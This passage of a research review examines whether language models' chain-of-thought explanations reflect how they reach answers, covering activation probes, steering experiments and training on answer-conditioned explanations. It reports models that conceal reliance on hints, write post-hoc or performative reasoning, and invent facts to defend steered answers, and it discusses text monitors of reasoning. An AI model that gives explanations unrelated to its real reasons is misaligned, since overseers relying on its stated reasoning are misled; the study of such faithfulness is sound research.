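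They tested eight models on multiple-choice questions about common sense, law school admission test questions and graduate-level science questions. Three were ordinary instruction-tuned models, two had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, and three were distilled models trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. The distilled models changed their initial answer 65% of the time, compared with 25% for the instruction-tuned models and 24% for the reasoning models. When the reasoning models changed their answer, they were more likely than the instruction-tuned models to be correcting a mistake.

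The instruction-tuned models' confidence was mostly flat, except on harder tasks such as the graduate science questions. The distilled models' confidence often rose sharply near the end, frequently at the last step. Lewis-Lim and colleagues take this as a sign that the models needed the whole text. But Lanham and colleagues observe that the answer almost always appears in the final steps of a chain of thought, so the rise may only show that the model had just written it down. The distilled models may also be unusually bad at answering without reasoning, because they learned from examples that included it.

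Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found a similar jump in several families of reasoning models, but well before the reasoning ended. The models moved from passing guesses to a stable, confident answer, often in a single step, and later steps didn't change its probability. Stopping at that point shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with little effect on performance. In these cases, the model settled on its answer after it started writing but before it finished, so an explanation can include steps that helped produce the answer, followed by steps that didn't.

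### Reading the answer from activations

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict a model's final answer from its activations at the last token before the reasoning. They tested five instruction-tuned models on four kinds of yes-or-no question. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B. AUC is the probability that the probe scores a random "yes" item higher than a random "no" item, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

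| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Probe's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Judging social behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Judging whether a sports sentence is plausible | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The probe was least accurate on logical deduction, where reasoning helped most. We would expect this if the model works out those answers as it writes. The other four models also had their lowest AUC on logical deduction, between 0.69 and 0.78.

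A model can still need its explanation even when a probe predicts its answer with a high AUC. Cox and colleagues took 50 sports questions that Gemma 2 9B had answered correctly and replaced its reasoning with an ellipsis. The model changed its answer on 52% of them, although the probe's AUC was 0.956. The activations evidently contained information that predicted the answer, but the model often needed the text to arrive at it. For most other combinations of model and task, removing the reasoning changed at most 20% of the answers.

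*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested two larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on easy and hard questions. The easier ones were exam questions from MMLU that mostly test recall, and the harder ones were graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond. At each point in the reasoning, a probe predicted the final answer from the activations so far. A separate language model, the monitor, read the text so far and named an answer only if the text had indicated one.

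On MMLU, the probe was accurate almost from the beginning, while the monitor caught up later. Boppana and colleagues call text "performative" when the model is already confident of an answer but the text doesn't reveal it. They measured this by comparing how quickly the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose, where 0 means they rose together. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on MMLU and only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The difference between the two benchmarks was smaller for GPT-OSS, which scored 0.435 and 0.227.

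When DeepSeek-R1 was asked what "New World Order" meant, it wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, although the probe was over 90% confident of the answer from the start. On a question about Python 3, the probe first predicted an answer that was right only for Python 2. Later the model identified the difference between versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed. Backtracking and reconsideration were about twice as common per step in responses where the probe wasn't highly confident throughout, so they seem to reflect real uncertainty more often than not.

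Other studies find early signs of decisions about what to do. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, used probes to predict whether two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, would call a software tool. Before any reasoning, the probes had an AUC above 0.90 on both benchmarks with both models. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reports that a probe at the first reasoning token could predict whether a model would refuse a request, with a balanced accuracy of 0.763 to 0.878. (Balanced accuracy gives refusals and compliance equal weight, so chance is 0.5.)

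### What a probe may be reading instead

A probe can succeed by detecting something in the question that correlates with the answer. In the tool experiments, some prompts offered no suitable tool, and a probe could learn to detect those prompts whether or not the model had decided anything. Cox and colleagues acknowledge a similar possibility. Their probes seem to have picked up general concepts that suggest the answer in context, such as "impossible" for anachronisms.

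Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, point out that a probe may also be detecting the next word. When a model discusses several options, its activations just before it names one must contain the information needed to write that name. They gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers and probed its activations at the token just before it first named a wrong candidate. A probe for the candidate it was about to name was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 23% by chance. A probe for the final answer was right only 22.1% of the time, compared with 19% by chance.

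They found the opposite with a different model, task and type of probe. On MMLU questions, the probe's accuracy in predicting Qwen3-8B's final answer was 63 percentage points higher than always guessing the most common letter. For predicting the next option the model mentioned, the gain was 23 points. The probe could also predict the final answer before the model had mentioned any option. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the time, so it wasn't just solving the questions itself. But Han and colleagues say that accurate prediction doesn't establish when the model committed to its answer.

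Activations can also suggest that a model decided later than it did. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) used a logit lens, a tool that translates activations into likely next words. In one mathematics problem, the answer became visible only as the model wrote "Therefore, the minimum value is 16", after the step that contained the real inference. The lens may have detected the model preparing to write the number rather than working out the solution. But sometimes a lens finds the answer very early. In an example from *MicroLens* (2026), "Canberra" was already the top-ranked word at the final question mark, long before Gemma-3-4B wrote "Australia" in its reasoning.

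### Changing the activations

To check whether the information a probe finds affects the answer, researchers can alter it. Cox and colleagues calculated the difference between the average activations before "yes" and "no" answers, then added a multiple of it as the model wrote:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha\,(\mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}).$$

Here $h$ is the original activation, $\mu_{\text{yes}}$ and $\mu_{\text{no}}$ are the two averages, and $\alpha$ sets the strength and direction of the push. This technique, called steering, changed answers in all five models more often than pushes of the same size in random directions.

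The steered models sometimes invented facts to support their new answer, such as "Lionel Messi is a basketball player". In other cases, they gave correct reasons and ignored them. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, then rejected the statement "Limes is the cheapest." Cox and colleagues had a language model classify 200 randomly chosen steered explanations. It classified 108 as having both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow. Many of the changed answers may therefore reflect damaged reasoning more than a skilful defence of a new belief.

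The push also continued through the final answer, so it could have changed the answer directly, regardless of any answer the model had settled on before the explanation. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest stopping the push before the model states its answer.

Esakkiraja and colleagues used the same technique to make models call a tool or stop them from calling one. At the strongest settings, it changed 11% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model, benchmark and direction. A push taken from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool available set the volume. Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't play music, but when steered, it reasoned that the right action was to set the volume to 100.

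This shows that a model can write reasons for a decision forced on it, but not how often models do so without steering. Steering also had a negligible effect when Cox and colleagues tried it on GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model, even on anachronisms, where the probe's AUC was above 0.9. They suggest that reasoning models may depend more on what they write, although their method may be too weak to control such models.

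### An early answer can have a true explanation

Suppose a model reads the swing pair, immediately detects that the woman may not be the child's mother, and settles on "neutral" for that reason. It then writes that "woman" does not imply "mother". The explanation came after the decision and had no effect on it, but it accurately states the reason for it. Lanham and colleagues also write that reasoning can be either post-hoc or unfaithful without being the other.

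Lewis-Lim and colleagues found both kinds of mismatch when they added hints to questions. Some distilled models became more confident in the hinted answer as they reasoned but never acknowledged using the hint, so their text influenced the answer but left out an important cause. The reasoning models were usually confident in the hinted answer from the start, even when they went on to acknowledge the hint. In those cases, the text described a real influence on the answer but did not itself influence it.

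*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) also finds that early answers and unfaithful explanations tend to occur on different questions. Models mostly gave the same answer with and without reasoning when their initial belief was strong, but unfaithful explanations were more likely when it was weak. Treating an unchanged answer as a sign of unfaithfulness could therefore flag the wrong explanations.

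An early answer doesn't have to be final, either. On questions about anachronisms, Cox and colleagues could predict all five models' answers almost perfectly before the models wrote their reasoning. Yet when they replaced correct reasoning with similar text that implied the opposite answer, the models changed 52% to 78% of their answers. So an explanation that confirms the early answer still matters if a different explanation could have changed that answer.

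Researchers would need to know what the early answer was based on, as well as when it appeared, to tell these cases apart. For the swing pair, they could edit the premise to say that the woman is the child's mother and ask for the label before any explanation. If the model relied on the missing relationship, its early answer should move from neutral towards entailment. If it relied on a word common in neutral hypotheses, the answer should stay the same until they remove that word.

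They would also need to edit the explanation while keeping the question the same. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the issue as whether information reaches the answer through the written reasoning or directly from the prompt. The table shows the results to expect in each case.

| What the explanation does | Answer before the explanation | After editing the cited fact in the question | After editing the reason in the explanation |
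|---|---|---|---|
| Reports a reason already used | same as final | early answer changes | final answer stays |
| Rationalizes | same as final | early answer stays | final answer stays |
| Helps to produce the answer | different or uncertain | final answer changes | final answer changes |

None of the studies above includes all three checks on the same questions. The edits would need controls, because adding the word "mother" to the premise also increases its overlap with the hypothesis, and a model could respond to that alone. Comparing several wordings of the same fact, along with edits that add the word without establishing the relationship, would help separate the effect of the fact from the effect of the overlap.

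## What do models learn from explanations written with the right answer in view?

Training on explanations written from known answers raised the accuracy of some early models, which had few explanations to learn from. In newer reasoning models, it has often lowered accuracy on mathematics, sometimes by more than 15 points, even when every explanation ends in the right answer. More of this loss comes from how the writer uses the answer, for example by stating it near the start, than from simply seeing it, which seems to explain little of the loss.

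### Why researchers show the model the answer

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* that many questions have verified answers, but few of these come with a written derivation. Paying people to write derivations is expensive, so researchers have models write them instead.

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) built the best-known system of this kind. They started with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and about ten worked examples. In each round, the model wrote an explanation and then an answer for every training question. The researchers kept the explanations that ended in the correct answer, fine-tuned the original model on them, and used the improved model for the next round.

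This loop eventually stalls because the questions the model gets wrong never produce any training text. For those questions, Zelikman and colleagues put the correct answer in the prompt as a hint and ask the model again. For example, the prompt marks "grocery cart" as the correct answer to a question about where you put your grapes just before checking out. They delete the hint before training, so the model learns to write the explanation as if it had never seen the answer.

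| Task | Trained on answers only | STaR without hints | STaR with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 60.0% | 68.8% | 72.5% |
| GSM8K (grade-school word problems) | 5.8% | 10.1% | 10.7% |

Most of the improvement came from the model's own successful attempts. Hints added 3.7 points on CommonsenseQA and only 0.6 on GSM8K, where the version with hints also trained for ten more rounds. On addition problems, hints mainly made learning faster. With them, accuracy on two-digit sums rose from below 1% to 32% after one round, and the model could learn sums of several lengths at once instead of mastering one length before starting the next.

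The hints may have helped on CommonsenseQA by adding harder questions to the training data. Hinted explanations covered only 8.5% of the training questions, but the share the model solved without a hint also rose, from 69.7% to 78.2%. Zelikman and colleagues tried to get the same benefit by sampling more varied attempts without hints, but this produced more correct answers with bad reasoning and led to worse models.

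STaR checks only the final answer, so bad explanations can pass. For a question about what someone might get from learning about science, the model's explanation was that "learning about science would increase knowledge", which mostly restates the answer. Crowd workers preferred STaR's explanations to the human ones in CoS-E, but they judged a version trained without hints.

### The case for conditioning on the answer

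Training on explanations that depend on the correct answer has a sound mathematical justification. Like the argument by Lin and colleagues, it starts from Bayes' rule, which shows that the posterior $p(e \mid x, y^*)$ is proportional to $p(e \mid x)\, p(y^* \mid x, e)$.

Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, show that this posterior is the right training target for a model that explains before it answers. The aim is to raise $p(y^* \mid x)$, the total probability of the correct answer over all the explanations the model might write. Suppose a fixed rule reads the answer off the end of the explanation, so the model has only the explanation to learn. If $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the direction in which to change them is

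$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y^* \mid x) = \sum_e p_\theta(e \mid x, y^*)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(e \mid x).$$

The right-hand side is the average result of sampling explanations from the posterior and training the model to write them from the question alone.

For example, suppose a model writes a sound derivation 20% of the time and a guess presented as reasoning 80% of the time. Derivations reach the correct answer with probability 0.9 and guesses with probability 0.3. The model then reaches the correct answer by derivation with probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 and by guessing with probability 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, for a total of 0.42. Derivations therefore make up 0.18 / 0.42 ≈ 43% of the explanations that reach the correct answer, and guesses make up the other 57%.

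Most of the training text is still guesswork, but the share of derivations has more than doubled. If the model learns these proportions exactly, it will be right 56% of the time instead of 42%. Each further round of sampling and training triples the odds of a derivation, so derivations make up 69% of the explanations after two rounds and 87% after three. A model can improve by learning from a mixture of good and bad explanations, as long as the good ones lead to the correct answer more often than the bad ones.

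Like the proof by Lin and colleagues, this argument fails if a model prompted with the answer doesn't sample from the posterior. Suppose the same model, when shown the answer, writes a derivation only 10% of the time and a guess presented as reasoning 90%, because inventing support for a known answer is easy. Every explanation ends with the correct answer, so a filter on the final answer removes none of them. Training on this text would reduce the model's accuracy from 42% to 36%.

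A model can sample from the posterior without seeing the answer by attempting the question repeatedly and keeping the explanations that reach the right answer. This is slow for hard questions, since a model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts needs a hundred attempts on average for each usable explanation. Showing the model the answer as a hint is faster, but hard questions are also the ones where it is least likely to know a sound derivation.

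### Pasting in the answer

Phan and colleagues use hints only to start training. Their method stores one explanation per question, initially written with the correct answer as a hint. Whenever training returns to that question, the model tries again without the hint, and a correct attempt replaces the stored explanation. With Google's PaLM 2-M on GSM8K, this method reached 74.7%, compared with 53.5% for STaR and 58.6% for training on human explanations. Keeping only correct attempts made without hints, with four tries per question, reached 77.9%. These figures don't isolate the effect of hints, because STaR also trained for many steps on a single fixed set of explanations, which the model seemed to memorize.

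Phan and colleagues also tried training a second model, called a guide, to imitate the posterior while seeing the answer. In some runs, the guide learned to write nothing. In others, it reasoned as if it couldn't see the answer until the end, then inserted the answer whether or not it followed from the reasoning. They compared the guide's word probabilities with those of a model that saw only the question, using a measure that is zero when two distributions are identical. In one run, the difference was 0.61 for the reasoning and 42.5 for the final answer.

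STaR sometimes produced the same kind of text when its training included examples with hints. In one question, Billy bought coffee and waited for his wife to arrive from France. The model wrote that people wait for flights at an airport, then concluded, "Therefore, the answer is train station", which was the official answer. Knowing the answer hadn't biased this explanation, which supports "airport" instead. But an explanation like this teaches a student model to answer without using its own reasoning.

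### Three measures of dependence on the answer

Peng and colleagues studied how strongly an explanation depends on the answer when the model writing it can see that answer. Their "answers" are full chatbot responses to user requests, not short labels. Given a request and its response, a model writes the reasoning that might have led from one to the other. They used requests from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, and responses from Qwen3-Max. They proposed three measures.

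Lexical anchoring is the share of the response's distinctive words that also appear in the reasoning. Rare words count for more, and words already in the request don't count. It detects copying but misses paraphrases.

Trajectory anchoring measures how much easier the reasoning is to predict, word by word, when the response is visible. If $a$ is the response, $e_{<t}$ is the reasoning before position $t$, and $H$ is the entropy of the next word, the score is

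$$\frac{1}{|e|} \sum_t \left[ H(\cdot \mid x, e_{<t}) - H(\cdot \mid x, a, e_{<t}) \right].$$

A high score means the response removed much of the model's uncertainty about what to write next. To save computation, Peng and colleagues measured this at five points in each text instead of at every word.

Probabilistic anchoring works in the other direction and measures how much the reasoning helps predict the response. If $\ell(a \mid \cdot)$ is the average log-probability of the response's words, the score is

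$$\frac{\ell(a \mid x, e) - \ell(a \mid x)}{-\ell(a \mid x)},$$

with negative values set to zero. For example, if the response takes an average of 2 bits per word to predict from the request alone and 1.8 bits with the reasoning added, the score is 0.1. Good reasoning should predict the response to some extent, so the ideal score isn't zero.

### Telling the model to hide the answer

An obvious remedy is to tell the model not to reveal the answer until the end. Peng and colleagues tried this instruction and a more forceful version with Qwen3-4B-Thinking. They also tried their own method, in which the model plans the structure of its reasoning before writing it.

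| Instruction | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the response | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Don't reveal it until the end | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Same, more forcefully | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Write a skeleton first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Telling the model to hide the answer slightly reduced copying but raised trajectory anchoring from 47.5 to 52.5. Peng and colleagues compare this to telling someone not to think of a white bear. The model has to keep track of the answer to avoid revealing it, so the answer influences the text even more.

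The table's scores are adjusted so that 0 is the average for reasoning written without the response and 50 is the median of the four methods. The unadjusted trajectory scores rose from 0.315 to 0.347, or about 10%. On Qwen3-8B, the adjusted score rose only from 49.6 to 50.8, and the more forceful instruction gave 50.4. An earlier version of the work also seemed to show an increase on a different measure, but the effect disappeared in a more careful rerun, and Peng and colleagues stopped using that measure.

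Part of the increase may also come from how the measure works. Once the reasoning has stated the answer, showing the model the answer again adds little information. If the instruction delays that statement, the visible answer remains informative for longer, and the score can rise even if the model relies on the answer no more than before. This would matter most for short answers. Outside ratings are also inconclusive. Claude Opus 4.6 rated reasoning written under the instruction as very slightly more driven by the answer than ordinary reasoning (3.59 against 3.56 on average), while GPT-5.4 rated it slightly less so (4.38 against 4.48). The instruction clearly did little to reduce dependence on the answer, but the evidence that it increased that dependence is weak.

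In Peng and colleagues' own method, the model first writes a skeleton, which is a list of steps. Each step has a tag, such as "plan", "inference" or "backtrack", and a short description without specific results, such as "calculate the ratio" instead of "calculate 0.5". The model then follows the skeleton to write the full reasoning. It can see the response throughout, but the skeleton gives it something else to follow. All three scores fell on both models.

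Lower scores could mean vaguer reasoning. To check, Peng and colleagues had a judge decide whether each text matched the response in its request, position and type of output. This was true of 98.9% of the skeleton-first texts and 99.6% of the ordinary ones. Most vague texts would pass this check, so the performance of models trained on the reasoning is more informative.

### What the students learned

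Peng and colleagues had a large model, Qwen3-235B, write reasoning for 100,000 requests, then fine-tuned much smaller models on it. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B. In the last row, the model that wrote the reasoning had been fine-tuned to use skeletons. ArenaHard consists of difficult open-ended requests, MultiChallenge tests long conversations, and AIME is a mathematics competition for strong high-school students.

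| Reasoning in the training data | ArenaHard | MultiChallenge | GPQA-Diamond | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | – | 58.1 | 70.0 |
| Ordinary, response visible | 50.8 | 38.2 | 49.5 | 33.3 |
| Told to hide the response | 51.5 | 35.5 | 51.0 | 35.0 |
| Told more forcefully | 52.8 | 33.0 | 51.2 | 33.3 |
| Skeleton first | 56.3 | 39.4 | 53.2 | 40.0 |
| Skeleton first, fine-tuned writer | 59.5 | 41.2 | 56.6 | 44.2 |

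The most striking result is the fall from 70.0 to 33.3 on AIME, which Peng and colleagues take as evidence that reasoning written from known answers teaches harmful habits. But they also say that the training data had no mathematics comparable to competition problems. Fine-tuning a reasoning model on 100,000 ordinary chatbot requests could well damage its mathematics even if the writer hadn't seen the responses. The table has no student trained on reasoning written without seeing the response, so we can't tell how much of the fall came from seeing it. Qwen3-32B fell less, from 73.3 to 56.7.

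In a smaller experiment that allows a closer comparison, Peng and colleagues trained two students on reasoning for 16,000 requests. Qwen3-Max-Preview wrote the first student's reasoning without seeing a response and the second's with the response visible. The first student scored 45.2 on ArenaHard and the second 44.0. When Kimi 2.5 wrote the reasoning instead, the scores were 37.8 and 35.4. Both differences favour reasoning written without the response, but they are far smaller than the drop on AIME and are reported without error estimates.

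Skeleton-first reasoning scored 48.2 and 39.6 in the same experiment, beating answer-blind reasoning both times even though its writer could see the response. So hiding the answer from the writer isn't the only way to get good training text. These results don't establish that lower anchoring caused the improvement, because the skeleton also makes the reasoning more organized, which could help a student by itself. Telling the writer to hide the response also raised trajectory anchoring, yet students trained on that text did slightly better than the ordinary ones on ArenaHard and worse on MultiChallenge.

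### A controlled test with short answers

*Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the comparison that the AIME result lacks, using short final answers instead of full responses. Qwen3-8B wrote reasoning for mathematics problems from two prompts. One contained only the problem, and the other also gave the correct answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it. Lee and colleagues kept 935 problems for which both prompts produced a correct solution, then fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3-8B on the solutions from each prompt.

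On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the answer-blind student scored 95.1%, compared with 95.2% for the original model. The student trained on answer-visible reasoning scored 78.9%. On AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, the answer-blind student scored 71.7% and the answer-visible student scored 44.4%. Both students trained on the same problems with correct final answers, so neither a lack of math in the training data nor wrong answers can explain the gap. Answer-visible reasoning was also shorter, but cutting the answer-blind reasoning to the same length barely changed the score of the student trained on it.

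They then kept the answer visible and changed only the instruction that came with it.

| Instruction given with the answer | Student's accuracy on MATH-500 | Loss compared with answer-blind |
|---|---|---|
| Write reasoning that arrives at it | 78.9% | 16.2 points |
| Derive first, then state the answer | 90.7% | 4.3 points |
| Neutral instruction ("final-check") | 93.7% | 1.3 points |
| Neutral instruction ("out-of-band") | 94.3% | 0.7 points |

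Seeing the answer therefore lowered the score by about a point at most. Even that is hard to distinguish from chance, because the answer-blind student's score varied by 0.8 points between training runs. The request to work towards the answer caused nearly all of the drop. Asking the model to derive the answer before stating it recovered most of the loss, although a similar instruction helped Peng and colleagues very little. A short answer may be easier to ignore than a full response, which supplies wording and structure as well as a conclusion.

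The answer appeared in the first fifth of the reasoning in 47.4% of the answer-visible texts and 26.6% of the answer-blind ones. Lee and colleagues trained one student only on the answer-visible texts where the answer appeared early, and another only on the other answer-visible texts. The first scored 64.2% and the second 86.2%. Students trained on answer-blind reasoning for the same two groups of problems scored 94.0% and 94.8%.

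They also deleted the line that first stated the answer from each early-answer text, typically about 1.4% of the text, and trained a new student on the rest. It scored 88.8%, up from 64.2%. This suggests a narrower problem than the one Lee and colleagues describe, in which answer-visible reasoning is a backward justification from start to finish. Most of the remaining text was good enough to learn from, although the model had written it with the answer in view. Stating the answer early was harmful because the student learns to do the same when it has no correct answer to state.

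The student picked up the habit of stating its answer early. On MATH-500, where it saw no answers, it stated its final answer in the first fifth of its reasoning 48.7% of the time, compared with 36.5% for the answer-blind student. Among problems that both students and the original model solved, the figures were 45.2% and 35.8%. It also wrote longer solutions than the answer-blind student, despite having trained on shorter ones, and failed to finish 7.4% of the problems, compared with 0.4% for the answer-blind student.

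When Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment on eight reasoning models, the losses ranged from 1.2 to 29.8 points. Losses were larger in models that moved the answer further forward when they could see it. A version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning lost only 1.2 points, and seeing the answer didn't change how early the model stated it. But this model also fell from 77.8% to 65.8% after training on reasoning it had written without seeing the answer, so this kind of training can hurt a model even when the answer is hidden.

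Using hints only for failed problems, as STaR does, still lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 4.0 points. STaR improved results on CommonsenseQA, but under very different conditions. It used GPT-J, a weak model, to answer multiple-choice questions about everyday life, where an explanation may need only one relevant fact. Qwen3-8B could already solve most of the mathematics problems, so its score had more room to fall.

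On the multiple-choice tests MMLU and GPQA-Diamond, the answer-visible and answer-blind students in the newer study did about equally well, and Lee and colleagues conclude that the harm is confined to tasks that need a derivation. However, the students had apparently trained on mathematics, so this result shows only that the harm didn't spread to multiple-choice questions, not what a model learns from gold-conditioned explanations of labels such as "entailment". *Beyond the Answer* (2026) cites the study as controlled evidence that answer-conditioned explanations can do harm even when the final answer is correct.

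### Hints for a model that writes verdicts

A reward model scores other models' responses so that those models can learn from the scores. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek-GRM, a reward model that writes the principles it will apply and a critique of each response before it gives scores. Its label is a judgment of quality, so this explanation-first model is closer to the classifiers in earlier sections than a mathematics model is.

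To collect training text, Liu and colleagues had a model judge responses whose correct ranking they already knew. They kept the critiques that led to the correct verdict and discarded cases easy enough that every attempt succeeded. The model rarely got some harder cases right, so they also used "hinted sampling", in which the prompt identifies the best response. They noticed that the model sometimes took shortcuts in its hinted critiques, especially on reasoning tasks.

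| Critiques in the training data | Average score on reward benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Neither kind | 66.1 |
| Hinted only | 67.4 |
| Unhinted only | 68.0 |
| Both | 68.8 |

Hinted critiques helped on their own, and adding them to the unhinted ones raised the score by 0.8 points. They helped less than the unhinted critiques did, and Liu and colleagues tentatively attribute this to the shortcuts. The model also had only one hinted attempt per case but several unhinted ones, so the two kinds of critique may have differed in quantity and difficulty. Still, the results show no sign of the large losses found in mathematics. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 69.9 by rewarding the model for correct verdicts in critiques it wrote without hints.

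### When the teacher has seen the solution

In a more recent method, called on-policy self-distillation, the explanations come from a model that hasn't seen the answer, but the feedback comes from one that has. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) uses the same model in both roles. As the student, it sees only the question and writes its own solution. As the teacher, it also sees a correct solution, $c$, and calculates how likely it would have been to write each next word of the student's text. Training reduces the difference between the two sets of probabilities:

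$$L = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\left( p(\cdot \mid x, e_{<t}) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x, c, e_{<t}) \right),$$

where KL is the measure of difference that Phan and colleagues used for their guide.

The student trains on its own text, which avoids the mismatch that teacher forcing creates, and it gets feedback on every word instead of a single score at the end. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* reports better results on mathematics than training on another model's finished text, and greater efficiency than reinforcement learning. But the student learns to match a teacher that is given the solution. Where the teacher is confident because the next step is in its input, the student learns to be equally confident without that information.

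In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured how much seeing the solution changes a model's writing. They gave a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model 100 problems that it usually got wrong, and counted how often it used ten words that tend to mark uncertainty, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check".

| What the model saw | Correct | Average length in tokens | Words marking uncertainty |
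|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Problem and short written solution | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| Problem and full solution with its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

When given only the short solution, the model expressed doubt nearly as much as it did without help. When given the full reasoning, it mostly repeated a condensed version and stopped expressing doubt. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding that a visible answer does little harm by itself.

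Kim and colleagues then trained the model on either 800 correct texts written without help or 800 written with the full solution in view. Accuracy on AIME 2024 was 54.8% before training, 51.0% after training on the unaided texts and 20.2% after training on the guided ones. They attribute the larger drop to the loss of expressed uncertainty, because a model that never writes "wait" has fewer chances to notice a mistake. But the guided texts were also about one-sixth as long, so the model may have learned to stop too soon.

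They tested their explanation by penalizing the ten words during ordinary reinforcement learning, without showing the model a solution. Accuracy fell, though by less than in self-distillation. The solutions also became shorter, so the test doesn't fully separate the effect of expressing less doubt from the effect of writing less. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), an earlier paper by the same group, trained two models on their own correct solutions with the expressions of uncertainty suppressed. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, one model fell from four correct answers (13.3%) to two (6.7%), and the other from five (16.7%) to one (3.3%).

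A student model can do well by writing as if it already knows the solution when new questions closely resemble those it has studied. In chemistry, self-distillation produced shorter solutions and higher accuracy than ordinary reinforcement learning. Kim and colleagues point out that the chemistry dataset has only six main types of question, which appear in both training and testing, while their mathematics data had about 14,000 different problems and the tests used new ones. When they trained on 128 mathematics problems or fewer, self-distillation quickly improved scores on those problems but made the model worse on unfamiliar ones.

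The gains from self-distillation may not all come from showing the teacher the solution. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) compared teachers with and without a solution when the teacher could reason at length and the student could not. Even a teacher that saw only the problem could improve the student, because extended reasoning already gave it an advantage. An experiment that changes both the teacher's reasoning mode and its access to the solution can't show which one helped.

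*One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) tested whether a teacher that sees the correct answer works it out or just accepts it, by replacing that answer in the prompt with a wrong one. On 44 multiple-choice science questions, the teacher ended up with the planted answer 59.1% of the time, about four to five times as often as a teacher whose prompt had no place for an answer. The teacher didn't accept every answer it was given, but it defended wrong ones too often to be relying mainly on its own derivation when the answer is right.

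Several recent proposals therefore change the information given to the teacher. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review, attributes the harm to the kind of information the teacher gets rather than to self-distillation itself, and notes that a teacher given the answer stops expressing hesitation. *Is More Privileged Information Better?* (2026) replaces the full solution with guidance about the structure of the problem, for much the same reason that Peng and colleagues use skeletons. A full solution ties useful mathematical relationships to one order, wording and set of calculations, which a student can't reproduce on a new problem. *Beyond the Answer* starts from the student's attempt and uses the supplied evidence to repair it, so the training text stays closer to something the student could have written. It treats the repaired reasoning only as training material and doesn't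 assume it describes how any model reached its answer.
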